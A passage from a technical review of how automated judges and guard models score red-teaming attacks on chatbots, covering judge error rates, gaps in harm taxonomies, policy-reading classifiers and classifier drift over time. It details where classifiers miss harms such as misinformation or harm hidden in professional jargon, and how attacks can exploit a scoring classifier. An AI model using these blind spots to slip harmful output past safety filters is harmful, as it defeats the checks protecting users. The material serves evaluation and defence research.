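The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 successes, and 14 of those misses were also replies to misinformation requests, such as requests for fake news or fake reviews. A missing category can't explain these 14 misses, because the classifier judges each reply against the behaviour requested, and HarmBench includes misinformation among its seven categories of behaviour. But its criteria require an "unambiguous and non-minimal" instance of the behaviour, whereas the annotator accepted false content that could plausibly cause harm. Some of the misses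 may therefore be definition gaps.

The wording of the criteria probably isn't the whole explanation. The GPT-4o judge that answered yes or no used rules very similar to HarmBench's, but it missed only 9 successes across both models, while the HarmBench classifier missed 21. The HarmBench classifier is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B, an older and weaker model than GPT-4o, and it read only the first 1,500 characters of each reply, so some of its misses are likely to be plain errors. If misinformation is hard to recognise even for a judge told to look for it, adding a category to OpenAI's service might recover only some of the 23 misses.

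Llama Guard 3 missed only three of the 48 successes, even though its published category list has no general category for misinformation. At least 23 of the successes were replies to misinformation requests, so it must have flagged at least 20 of those. But Wan and colleagues left the category list out of its prompt, so the result doesn't show how it performs with its official taxonomy. Rescoring the same replies with the list included would test that with little extra work.

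Wan and colleagues dropped a ninth judge, ToxiGuardrail, from the comparison, but its results show most clearly the effect of a poor match between classifier and harm. ToxiGuardrail was trained to detect toxic language, and most of the successful replies gave harmful instructions in civil language. It flagged 3 of the 1,040 replies, and none of those 3 was a success.

Some disagreements have no obviously right answer. When asked for fake news, Llama 3 wrote an absurd story about pirates who demand a victim's underwear. Llama Guard 3 and OpenAI's service flagged the story for violence, while the HarmBench classifier and GPT-4o's yes-or-no judge did not flag it. The annotator's rule varied with the severity of the request. For weapons or hacking, a reply that offered steps counted as harmful even if the steps wouldn't work, but a fake news story had to be believable enough to do harm. Another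 annotator could reasonably have chosen a different rule, which could have changed which judge looked most accurate.

The exact agreement figures could easily change, because they rest on one annotator and 48 successes. The annotator also couldn't always tell whether a claim about an unfamiliar country was false. The requests were all in English and came from one dataset. The target models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may produce harmful replies that are harder or easier to judge. The evidence that the choice of judge can reverse a ranking is stronger than the evidence for how often it does.

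*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) uses more human labels, 6,642 in all, for replies from four models under several attacks. In a balanced sample, where guessing would be right half the time, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to unmodified harmful requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. Mazeika and colleagues had reported 93% agreement with human labels. The new sample was unusually hard because people labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged, so the lower figures don't measure the classifier's accuracy on ordinary replies or identify harmful replies that the other judge missed. The difference between the two models does show that a classifier's accuracy can depend on which model wrote the replies.

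### How equal systems can get unequal scores

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) explains why this matters even when the same judge scores every system. It treats an attack success rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds by the standard the researchers care about. Comparing two rates is meaningful if the two probabilities are worth comparing and the rates measure them accurately.

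Studies often fail the first condition by giving attacks different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise a comparison in which one attack had 392 tries per request and the other had one. A request with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Judges with different category lists can create a similar mismatch. A success rate that includes misinformation and one that excludes it estimate different things, even if both judges apply their lists perfectly.

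The accuracy condition concerns the judge's errors. Let TPR be the share of truly harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. For one try per request, the average success rate that the judge will report is

```
expected rate = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)
```

In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, attacks on two systems, A and B, really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The expected success rates are nevertheless 46% for A and 60% for B. The error rates that produce these figures are easy to work out. Take 100 replies from each system, 50 harmful and 50 harmless:

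| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies flagged (of 50) | 38 (TPR 76%) | 45 (TPR 90%) |
| Harmless replies flagged (of 50) | 8 (FPR 16%) | 15 (FPR 30%) |
| Reported successes (of 100) | 46 | 60 |
| Correct verdicts (of 100) | 80 | 80 |

B looks much less safe only because the judge flags its replies more readily. Checking that the judge is equally accurate on both systems wouldn't reveal the problem, because its mistakes are mostly misses on A and mostly false alarms on B.

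Wan and colleagues' counts fit the same formula. OpenAI's service wrongly flagged 2.2% of Llama 2's harmless replies and 6.9% of Llama 3's. Because about 95% of the replies were harmless, false alarms account for 6.5 of the 7.7 percentage points in Llama 3's measured success rate. The service caught a smaller share of the real successes for Llama 3 (23%) than for Llama 2 (32%), but there were too few successes for this to matter much. A judge's false alarms can easily decide the ranking when attacks seldom work.

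Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a published case in which changing the judge reversed which model had the higher attack success rate. For one attack, the rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% with a ChatGPT judge.

A gap in a judge's taxonomy can make its error rate differ between systems even if it treats each kind of harm consistently. Suppose two chatbots each give harmful replies to 10% of attacks. The first chatbot's harmful replies are all threats, while the second's are half threats and half misinformation. If the judge catches 90% of threats, has no category for misinformation, and raises no false alarms, the measured attack success rates would be 9% and 4.5%. The second chatbot would look twice as safe because half of its harmful replies fall outside the judge's taxonomy.

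### The case for one shared judge

When Mazeika and colleagues introduced HarmBench, they argued that researchers should all use the same classifier to avoid conflicting judgements. They had found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier papers, with so little overlap that nobody could tell which attacks worked best. Changing the length of the replies alone could change a success rate by up to 30%. HarmBench standardised the reply length, the harmful behaviours and the classifier, which let them compare 18 attacks on 33 models.

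Mazeika and colleagues also anticipated that attacks would exploit the classifier if it both guided the search and scored the results. HarmBench therefore prohibits optimising an attack against its official classifier and supplies another for use during the search. On the labelled validation set, the official classifier made 41 errors and the substitute 51. Mazeika and colleagues considered the two sufficiently distinct because they had only 26 errors in common. However, that is more than 60% of the official classifier's errors, so an attack optimised to fool the substitute might often fool the official classifier too.

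A shared judge, like a shared category list, makes results from different laboratories easier to compare, but only on the harms it counts. Under HarmBench's criteria, a harmful reply doesn't count as a successful attack unless it is an instance of the requested behaviour. If a model refused to write malware but revealed somebody's address in the same reply, the attack would officially count as a failure.

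*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) uses a more sophisticated version of the shared judge. It tested eight open models on eleven kinds of hazard, first with plain requests and then with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. An ensemble of language models scored the replies. Each model's grade depends on its rate of violating replies divided by that of a fixed reference model. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns "Good" or better, specifically "Very Good", while one between 0.5 and 1.5 earns "Good" and one from 1.5 up to 3 earns "Fair".

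Dividing by a reference should cancel some of the error that affects all models alike, and the wide bands should keep small differences from changing the grade. In the example with systems A and B, the ratio is 60 to 46, or 1.3, so B would get the same "Good" as its equally safe reference. But the method would not have fixed the comparison between Llama 2 and Llama 3. With Llama 2 as the reference, Llama 3 would be graded "Good" using the human labels, "Fair" using OpenAI's service and "Very Good" using the HarmBench classifier.

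Maple and colleagues acknowledge that the judge's errors may vary between models, attacks and hazards, and so may not cancel evenly. Their own figures show that error rates measured on one set of replies may not hold for another. On 859 replies with human labels, the ensemble missed 16.4% of the violating ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. A judge with those error rates should flag at least 37.9% of any set of replies, even if none were violating. In the benchmark itself, the ensemble flagged only 11.08% of replies to plain requests and 18.65% of replies to jailbreaks. Its false alarm rate there must have been much lower, probably because the labelled replies were harder to judge.

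The benchmark's eleven hazards don't include misinformation in general, so a model that readily wrote fake news could earn the same grade as one that always refused to. Maple and colleagues also left out specialized advice, because their standard allows it with a disclaimer. They dropped one type of attack from the results because the ensemble couldn't judge it reliably. These decisions are reasonable for a benchmark that reports them openly, but they narrow what the shared grade measures.

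Adding more judges of the same kind may not help much. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found behaviours on which its judges almost always agreed with one another and were consistently wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues instead recommend measuring the judge's errors separately for each target system and attack, and correcting the success rates where the errors differ. For one try per request, rearranging their formula gives the correction:

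```
α = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)
```

For system A this is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16), and for system B it is (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30). Both equal 0.5, so the false difference disappears. The correction requires people to label a sample of replies from every system, including replies the judge passed, which is much more work than validating the judge once.

The correction also requires the judge to flag harmful replies more often than harmless ones. If a harm is missing from the category list and the judge flags it only as often as harmless replies, TPR and FPR are equal for that harm. The correction then divides by zero, and the measured success rate is the same however common the harm is.

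## Tests on harms that the classifier's categories leave out

That correction fails only if the classifier can't distinguish unlisted harms from harmless text. But a classifier trained on thousands of examples of hate, fraud and violence might learn what harmful text has in common and flag harms that nobody listed. A search would then earn rewards for unlisted harms, and the category list would matter much less. In Wan and colleagues' comparison, for example, Llama Guard 3 flagged most of the harmful misinformation even though it has no general category for misinformation.

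The objection conflates two abilities. Models are much better at calling a reply unsafe, which is enough to reward the attacker, than at noticing that no listed category fits, which would show the team that its list has a gap.

### Leaving topics out of the training data

Islam and Surdeanu (2026) tested the first ability directly in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*. Their classifier, LEG, labels a prompt safe or unsafe and highlights the words that explain the label. They trained one version on all of WildGuardMix, a public dataset that sorts harmful prompts into risk topics, and another on the same dataset after deleting every example of four randomly chosen topics. The table gives each version's F1 on test prompts about those four topics.

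| Topic | Trained on all topics | Trained without the four topics |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright violations | 87.3% | 62.2% |
| Disinformation | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Fraud and assisting illegal activities | 89.9% | 88.9% |
| Violence and physical harm | 98.7% | 100.0% |

LEG's performance dropped very little on three of the four topics, which supports the objection. Islam and Surdeanu conclude that LEG learned general signs of unsafe behaviour and didn't just memorise each topic's vocabulary.

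This result is less impressive because the training data still included topics similar to the ones removed. WildGuardMix has a separate topic for causing material harm through misinformation, so the version trained without the disinformation topic was still trained on something very close to it. Cyberattacks are fairly similar to fraud, and hate speech is fairly similar to violence. Copyright has no similar topic, and a request for the full text of a novel doesn't sound dangerous.

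The share of copyright prompts caught also probably fell by more than the F1 score did. The scores likely cover only harmful prompts, because the topics describe kinds of harm. If so, there are no false alarms, and the share of prompts caught is F1/(2 − F1). LEG would then have caught 77% of the copyright prompts after full training and 45% after training without the topic. Both scores fit a test set of as few as 31 copyright prompts (24 caught, then 14), so the true size of the drop is uncertain.

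The withheld prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts and may have shared their style. When Islam and Surdeanu trained the same model on NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 instead, it scored 75.6% on WildGuardMix's test prompts, compared with 86.9% after training on WildGuardMix, even though Aegis 2.0 has categories for all four withheld topics. The model's apparent ability to generalize to new harms may therefore come partly from learning the style of one dataset's harmful prompts. The two datasets also contain different numbers of disguised requests, which could explain some of the gap.

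LEG classifies only prompts, whereas a scoring classifier has to classify replies. A request to copy a book mentions copying, but the reply may contain only the copied text, such as the Emily Dickinson verse that Perez and colleagues' chatbot recited.

### Harm in professional language

*ExpGuard* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests classifiers on 2,275 examples from finance, medicine and law, in which technical terms often conceal the harm. In one prompt from the paper, a user asks how to obscure high "haircuts" in asset valuations. A haircut is a reduction in an asset's stated value to allow for risk, so the user wants help misleading people about the asset's worth. A classifier may label the prompt safe if its training didn't cover the term.

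| Classifier | F1 on prompts | F1 on replies |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| ShieldGemma | 17.3% | 9.3% |
| Llama Guard (original) | 59.3% | 46.5% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 75.5% | 75.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 71.1% | 84.2% |
| WildGuard | 84.4% | 77.4% |
| ExpGuard without its specialised training data | 85.3% | 92.0% |
| ExpGuard | 93.3% | 92.7% |

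A search that used Perspective or OpenAI's service as its reward would get almost no reward for finding these harms. Choi and colleagues cite a 2023 paper for OpenAI's service, so its score may not hold for the current version. Most of the guard models did far better, but their category lists also cover more of these harms. Llama Guard 2 and 3, for example, both have a category for specialized advice.

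The original Llama Guard's taxonomy covers criminal planning, and financial and legal misconduct is often criminal, but it has no obvious category for bad medical advice. Its F1 was 58.8% on financial replies, 44.8% on legal ones and 23.7% on medical ones. Llama Guard 2 scored about 23 percentage points higher in finance and in law, and 48 points higher in medicine. A taxonomy gap would produce this pattern, although Llama Guard 2 is also a newer model, which probably explains some of the gain in every field.

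ExpGuard itself gives the objection better support. Choi and colleagues retrained the model without any of its roughly 20,000 specialised examples, and it still scored 85.3% on prompts and 92.0% on replies. General safety data was evidently enough for most of the jargon. But that data included Aegis 2.0, which has categories for fraud and unauthorized advice, so the test used unfamiliar vocabulary but kinds of harm the model had already been trained on.

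Some of the labels are also debatable. Language models wrote the harmful prompts and assigned the first labels, and people with banking experience checked only the financial ones. The wider dataset labels a question about arbitrage betting as harmful, although Choi and colleagues acknowledge that such betting isn't always illegal.

### Harms under the wrong name

In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested the second ability, which is noticing when no category fits. They randomly deleted half the categories from a list, then showed models the shortened list with unsafe text and images. Each model had to decide whether any remaining category fitted and, if none did, suggest a name for the missing one. The table gives F1 for the first step.

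| Test set | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o-mini | ProGuard-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 (text) | 31.8% | 35.7% | 63.6% |
| OpenAI Moderation (text) | 27.5% | 33.9% | 67.9% |
| ProGuard (text) | 17.1% | 31.7% | 56.9% |
| BeaverTails-V (text with images) | 43.2% | 51.1% | 63.1% |
| ProGuard (text with images) | 30.4% | 43.0% | 60.3% |
| LlavaGuard (images) | 19.4% | 57.1% | 66.9% |
| ProGuard (images) | 15.0% | 48.4% | 57.6% |

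Yu and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini tended to force unsafe content into the remaining categories. On the simpler task of telling safe prompts from unsafe ones in Aegis 2.0, Gemini's F1 was 82.0% and GPT-4o-mini's was 83.5%, more than twice their scores for noticing a missing category.

ProGuard-7B did better because its training included lists with categories deleted, but it isn't clearly good at the task. If half the content belonged to deleted categories, a program that always answered "none fits" would have an F1 of about 67%. ProGuard-7B reaches that level on only two of the seven sets.

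Naming the missing harm was even harder. Yu and colleagues scored each suggested name from 0 to 100 for how closely it matched the deleted category in meaning. ProGuard-7B's average score ranged from 6 to 33 across the test sets, and GPT-4o-mini's was never above 9.

In red teaming, **forced fitting** helps the attacker find harms that the classifier's categories leave out, but it makes the report misleading. Suppose a company's list includes hate but not misinformation, and the attacker gets the target to invent a story about immigrants poisoning a reservoir. The classifier flags the story as hate, so the attacker is rewarded and goes on to elicit similar stories. But the report shows only a problem with hate, so the developers train the target to refuse hateful requests. The target may still invent stories about banks and vaccines, and the developers can't tell from the report that the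 list needs another category.

Something like this happened in Wan and colleagues' data, where two classifiers flagged the pirate story for violence although it was a reply to a request for fake news. Forced fitting also distorts any measure based on the labels. Under Yun and colleagues' category-based measure, the reservoir story would add no variety to a run that had already found hate. Rainbow Teaming's Llama Guard evaluation counts a success only if the reply violates the category of its own cell, so it could reject a harmful reply that the classifier had put in another category.

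Ordinary guard models lack the option that Yu and colleagues gave theirs. Llama Guard, for example, has to answer "safe" or give the code of a listed category, unless the caller adds a category for everything else. Its codes are unreliable even when the list is complete. Llama Guard 4 picked the right category for only 25% of the unsafe content when given the full Aegis 2.0 list, compared with 70% for OpenAI's shorter list. An odd label is therefore weak evidence that the list is missing a category, and somebody has to read the reply to check.

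### Classifiers that read a written policy

Some newer classifiers have no fixed list of harm categories. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes models that take a written policy together with the text to be judged, reason through the policy and then give a verdict. A traditional classifier instead learns from thousands of examples that people have labeled according to a policy, without being given the policy itself. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a gaming forum could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and start using it immediately. Llama Guard was an early step toward classifiers that work this way.

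If a classifier takes its policy as input and can apply rules unlike those in its training, developers could fix a gap in its taxonomy with a small edit to the policy. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) tested this ability in *DynaGuard* with 543 examples whose rules did not appear in their training data. Many of these rules, such as a ban on giving discounts, have nothing to do with safety in the usual sense. They cite Air Canada's liability for refunds that its chatbot offered by mistake as a harm far outside Llama Guard's categories.

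Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 13.1% on this test and WildGuard 20.9%, compared with 70.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 73.1% for the largest DynaGuard model. The comparison is a little unfair to Llama Guard 3, because Hoover and colleagues gave it the rules as one custom category, "Policy Violations", which is quite unlike the categories it was trained on. The test remains difficult for newer models. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters judged 71.8% of the cases correctly.

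Hoover and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on different data, and the results bear directly on the generalisation objection:

| Training data | F1 on WildGuard (safety) | F1 on unfamiliar rules |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 41.0% | 26.7% |
| Safety datasets | 79.6% | 33.3% |
| Written rules, with no safety categories | 68.0% | 75.4% |

Training on ordinary harms barely improved the model's handling of unfamiliar rules. What it learned about harm in general didn't help it recognise a violation that sounds harmless, such as a polite offer of a discount. Training on written rules helped much more with ordinary harms, although the model still did worse on them than it did after safety training. For harms that don't sound harmful, this favours classifiers that read a written policy, as long as the policy mentions those harms.

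Nandwana and colleagues present Roblox's guard model as able to generalise to taxonomies it hasn't seen, but their results show how easily a test can overstate this ability. On a test covering 23 of Roblox's own categories, the model had an F1 of 79.6%, against 66.3% for GPT-4o and 3.5% for Llama Guard 3. However, much of its training data was synthetic, with prompts based on the same Roblox policy. Without the synthetic data, the score fell to 20.3%. The version trained without that data also failed to produce valid verdicts on HarmBench, so wider problems may explain some of the drop. Even so, the 79.6% is mostly evidence that the model had learned Roblox's policy.

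OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) describes a test in which gpt-oss-safeguard received several policies at once and had to judge a text correctly under all of them. The larger version succeeded 46.3% of the time and the smaller one 43.6%. This standard is strict, since a model that judged each of five policies correctly 86% of the time would get all five right only 47% of the time if its errors were independent. Even so, a red team that pasted in a long list of policies should expect frequent mistakes about which one a reply had broken.

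OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a classifier called Iris that has 14 fixed categories and reads no policy. On the paper's own benchmark, Iris beat gpt-oss-safeguard by more than 10 F1 points, even though gpt-oss-safeguard was given the same 14-category policy. A benchmark tends to favour the classifier its makers built, and on public test sets a general-purpose reasoning model scored slightly higher than Iris. The paper also reports that the reasoning models' scores cluster near 0 and 1, so a red-teaming attacker rewarded with those scores would learn little from a near miss.

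Because reasoning is slow, OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers in areas such as biology and self-harm to select the content that its internal policy-reading model reviews. A red team that copied this arrangement to save money would again be limited by a fixed list of harms. It would miss any harm that the first classifier did not flag, however good the policy was.

### Deleting only the rule that was broken

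*LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) comes closest to testing how a classifier that reads a written policy handles a harm the policy doesn't list. The researchers took examples that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, which made "safe" the correct verdict. Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and in 82% when it reasoned first. The largest DynaGuard model, which was trained specifically to follow policies, did so in only 36%.

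This is a fault for a company that has deliberately allowed something, but it could help a red team, because the classifier may keep rewarding harms that the policy doesn't mention. This behaviour is the best evidence for the objection among policy readers, but a red team can't rely on it. When Li and colleagues removed the whole policy, all three models labelled almost everything safe, and F1 fell below 6%. A model that could reliably recognise harm on its own wouldn't need the other rules. Changing the order of the rules, which should make no difference, also cut DynaGuard's average accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%. Some of the remaining "unsafe" verdicts may therefore come from neighbouring rules or from the order of the list.

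Researchers treat this behaviour as a defect and are trying to remove it. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image classifiers by pairing one image with two policies that require opposite verdicts, and gives credit only when both answers are right. Li and colleagues train their own classifier to cite the number of each rule that a text breaks. The citations make its verdicts easier to check, but when a text contains a harm that no rule covers, the classifier can only answer "safe" or cite the wrong rule. As classifiers follow their policies more closely, the searches that use them depend more on which harms the policy's author thought of.

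### Who writes the missing rule

Policy readers make a gap much easier to close. A team that learns of a new harm can write a paragraph describing it and rescore its saved replies the same day, whereas before it needed thousands of labelled examples. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative, a set of specialised classifiers to which developers can add a module for each emerging threat. With either method, somebody has to notice the harm first, perhaps from annotators' notes, as NVIDIA's team did, or from live traffic.

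Teams that don't want to write their own policies can use published ones. OpenAI has released policies for protecting teenagers, initially in six areas, including harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges. Few general lists spell out those two subjects. But a developer who uses the policies also takes on any gaps in them, as with a borrowed category list.

A policy can also include a catch-all rule. When Hoover and colleagues converted existing safety datasets into policies, some of the rules were as broad as "Do not print harmful content". A red team could add a similar rule to its specific ones to catch unlisted harms, and record violations of it separately. Judging by LEG's results, the rule would probably catch unlisted harms that resemble familiar ones but miss many that look innocent, such as a copied page. Because models tend to choose a named category even when it doesn't fit,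 the team would do better to ask about the catch-all rule in a separate query that leaves out the other rules.

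## Changes over time in categories and classifiers

A company that red teams each new version of its chatbot will want to know whether the attack success rate is falling. If it drops from 9% to 6% in a year, the chatbot may have become safer, or the classifier may have changed.

### Four kinds of drift

Category drift can come from changes in the category list, its definitions, the classifier or the world. The table shows how each change affects a red-teaming result and what a team could learn by rescoring its stored replies with the current classifier.

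| What changes | Effect on the result | What rescoring reveals |
|---|---|---|
| A developer adds or removes a category | Replies of that kind start or stop counting as successes | Which stored replies change verdict |
| A developer rewrites a definition | Borderline replies change verdict under the same category name | The changed verdicts, but not always their cause |
| A developer retrains the model behind an unchanged label | Scores shift, often without notice | The full effect on the stored replies, if the old scores survive |
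| People meet new harms | The success rate covers less of what matters | Nothing, if the classifier is the same |

Rescoring understates the effect of a new category. In the earlier worked example, the trained attacker elicited the unlisted harm about 20 times, compared with about 1,000 times for the untrained one. If the developer later added the missing category, rescoring the trained attacker's replies would find at most 20 cases. The harm would look rare only because training had steered the attacker away from it. The team would need to run a new search with the new category in the reward.

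The effects of rewriting a category definition are hard to distinguish from those of retraining the model. With Llama Guard, a team can separate them by running the old and new models with both the old and the new category text. Perspective and OpenAI's service have fixed categories, so a team can't run this test on them. Their developers can reword a published definition without changing any scores, or retrain the model and change what a label means in practice without rewording its definition.

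New harms are the hardest to detect this way, because the stored replies may not contain any. Chatbots from 2022 mostly couldn't delete a user's files, so even a classifier with a perfect category for harmful agent actions would find almost none in their replies. New words for an old harm, such as a coded slur, can also make an unchanged classifier less accurate.

### The same text, two and a half years later

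The clearest measurement of drift is of Perspective's scores. In February 2023, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, which its creators had scored before September 2020 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The set contains about 100,000 sentences from web pages, each split into an opening and a continuation. Researchers give the openings to a language model and use Perspective to score what it writes next.

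After rescoring, about 10,000 openings moved from toxic to non-toxic at a cut-off of 0.5, and 232 moved the other way. The number of toxic openings fell from 21,744 to 11,676. Pozzobon and colleagues report this as a 49% fall, although their counts give 46%. The dataset's creators had chosen the sentences so that equal numbers fell in each quarter of the scale. After rescoring, 49% were in the lowest quarter and 5% in the highest. Perspective's scores for threats and severe toxicity shifted even more than its toxicity scores.

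Many of the largest changes corrected obvious mistakes. The score for an opening that described arthropods as invertebrate animals fell from 0.84 to 0.11, and the score for one about the Indonesian football club Semen Padang fell from 0.87 to 0.01. Some scores rose because the newer version caught swear words inside longer invented words. But these were the most extreme cases. The average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19, so many of the 10,000 may have crossed the cut-off by a small margin. Without new human labels, it is impossible to tell how many were corrections rather than new misses.

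The changes also affected comparisons between models. HELM, a Stanford benchmark, scored each model's output when the model was added and kept that score. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the output of all 37 models in April 2023, when the benchmark was about six months old. The share of toxic output changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th to 23rd place, where first place is the least toxic, because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. A Microsoft model dropped two places although its share stayed at 9.6%.

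The least toxic models hardly moved in the ranking. A change of 1.7 percentage points could move text-curie-001 twelve places only because many models had nearly equal scores, so the ranking would have been fragile even with a stable classifier. But HELM's users had no reason to suspect that part of the order depended on when each model was added to the benchmark.

Comparing a new method with old scores can also make the method look better than it is. The paper introducing UDDIA, a technique for making language models less toxic, compared it with older techniques using scores copied from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored all the techniques a few months after UDDIA's publication, its expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among 25 replies to a prompt, averaged over prompts) fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but it compared less favorably with the older techniques than it had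 originally. Some of its published advantage probably came from being scored with a more lenient version of Perspective than the older techniques were.

Rescoring only part of a dataset creates a similar problem. Researchers often report separate results for toxic and non-toxic prompts. If they rescore the replies but keep the prompts' 2020 labels, the toxic group still includes thousands of prompts that the newer version of the classifier scores as non-toxic. Pozzobon and colleagues found that models looked less toxic when they rescored only the replies than when they rescored the prompts too. A red team would have the same problem if it chose its starting prompts with one version of a classifier and judged the replies with another.

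Hartmann and colleagues describe Perspective's retraining as silent. The service had no changelog, and users couldn't avoid updates by requesting an older version. Jigsaw announced some updates in an online group but said it couldn't announce them all.

### When one tool filters and grades

Of the papers that Hartmann and colleagues reviewed, 29 used Perspective to filter training data. A developer scores a large body of text with Perspective, deletes whatever it flags and trains a language model on the rest. If the developer then uses Perspective to measure how toxic the model is, the evaluation is circular, because the filter and the test make the same mistakes.

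Suppose 2% of the training text is abuse that Perspective flags and another 2% is coded abuse that it misses. Filtering with Perspective removes only the first kind. If the trained model reproduces the remaining text in roughly the same proportions, the toxicity Perspective measures in its output falls from 2% to almost nothing, while the actual rate of abuse falls only from 4% to about 2%.

The filter's false alarms cause a different harm. Perspective flags African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, so filtering removes a disproportionate amount of such text. Hartmann and colleagues argue that this makes models worse at understanding the people who write it. A toxicity test wouldn't detect this, because a model that handles a dialect badly may still write polite replies.

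Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their account of this loop rests on qualitative evidence and their literature review, so it doesn't establish how large the effect is in any particular model. Drift could expose part of the effect. A developer who filtered text in 2020 with a cut-off of 0.5 would have discarded the opening about arthropods. Rescoring the discarded text in 2023 would have revealed that mistake, but not mistakes that both versions of the classifier made.

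Automated red teaming has a similar loop when developers use the same guard model to reward the attacker and to measure the target's improvement. If they train the target to refuse the prompts that succeed, the measured success rate can fall close to zero while the guard model's blind spots remain unchanged. Measuring with a newer version of the guard model would help only with the mistakes that its developers had fixed.

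### After Perspective closes

Perspective closes at the end of 2026, and Jigsaw offers no direct help with moving to another service. Nobody outside the company will then be able to repeat the rescoring by Pozzobon and colleagues. A chatbot released in 2027 can't get a Perspective score, so researchers who want to compare it with older chatbots will have to rescore the older replies with a different classifier, which is possible only if somebody kept those replies.

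To preserve what they could, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They collected the scores between 22 May and 28 August 2026 and recorded the time of each request, because Perspective doesn't report a version number. If Jigsaw changed the model during that period, researchers could at least use the times to identify suspect scores.

The archive contains scores and record numbers but not the texts, which users have to get from the original datasets. Some posts may no longer be available. Developers can use the archive to check how closely a replacement agrees with Perspective on text that Perspective has already scored. High agreement wouldn't show that the replacement is good at judging chatbots, since it could be missing the same harms that Perspective missed.

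### Revisions to OpenAI's service and Llama Guard

OpenAI has changed both the list of harm categories and the model behind its moderation service. *New and improved content moderation tooling* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) announced the service's launch on 10 August 2022. It was built to detect sexual, hateful and violent content and content that promotes self-harm. On OpenAI's forum, a developer complained in *Moderation Endpoint vs Content Filter alpha* that the new service passed a crude personal insult that an older OpenAI filter had caught. The insult wasn't sexual, hateful toward a group, violent or about self-harm, so the service probably passed it because the taxonomy had no category for it. By version text-moderation-007, the service had 11 categories, including harassment.

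On 26 September 2024, OpenAI introduced the current model, which added two categories for advice on illicit acts and recalibrated the scores to better match the probability of a violation. Another forum post, *Choose the latest Moderation model*, gives both versions' scores for a question about what artist could help with a murder. The older version didn't flag it and scored it 0.07 for violence. The newer version flagged it under both illicit categories (0.45 and 0.42) and under violence (0.40). Both versions had the violence category, so the new categories account for only part of the change.

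None of those scores reaches 0.5. A red team that relied on the service's own flag would have recorded a success only after the upgrade, while a team using its own cut-off of 0.5 would have recorded a failure both before and after. According to the same post, requests that didn't name a model still went to the older version. Two teams could therefore have used "OpenAI's moderation service" on the same day with different category lists.

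According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company notified developers on 28 April 2025 that it would retire the older version, which it shut down on 27 October 2025. Its documentation had told developers that choosing a fixed version, which OpenAI calls a snapshot, would keep a model's behaviour consistent, but this works only until OpenAI retires the snapshot.

Hartmann and colleagues criticise the service for offering a single "latest" name behind which the model may change, but OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a dated version of the current model as available to developers. Teams that use the "latest" name should expect changes, because OpenAI plans to upgrade the underlying model continuously. OpenAI warns that policies based on the model's scores may need recalibrating, although it said in 2024 that scores would be much more consistent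 across future models.

Some changes happen outside the main list of categories. On 16 November 2026, according to its *Changelog*, OpenAI released a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse, which only approved organisations can use. The main service still checks only text, not images, for sexual content involving minors, so a red team without approval gets no better coverage of such images than before.

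Meta has revised Llama Guard by releasing new models alongside the old ones. It released the original in December 2023, Llama Guard 2 in April 2024, the larger text version of Llama Guard 3 in July 2024, the smaller one that September, and Llama Guard 4 in April 2025. The list of harm categories grew in versions 2 and 3 but stayed at 14 in Llama Guard 4, which Meta built on a different base model and extended to images. Moving from the larger Llama Guard 3 to Llama Guard 4 therefore mostly changes the model and keeps the same category names.

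The earlier revisions to Llama Guard's categories make it difficult to follow one harm over time. The original version combined violence and hate in a single category, so its results can't be compared with a later success rate for hate alone. Meta also renumbered the categories, so the code S6 means a privacy violation in Llama Guard 2's output but specialized advice in Llama Guard 3's. A team that saved only the codes, without the version, could mistake a chatbot that reveals home addresses for one that recommends investments.

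Because Meta publishes the models' weights (the learned numbers that determine their behaviour), anyone who has downloaded an old version can keep using it. But repeating a result also requires knowing which categories were in the prompt, since users can rewrite them. Hartmann and colleagues point out that researchers have recorded versions of such prompts no more carefully than versions of models.

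### One set of replies, two success rates

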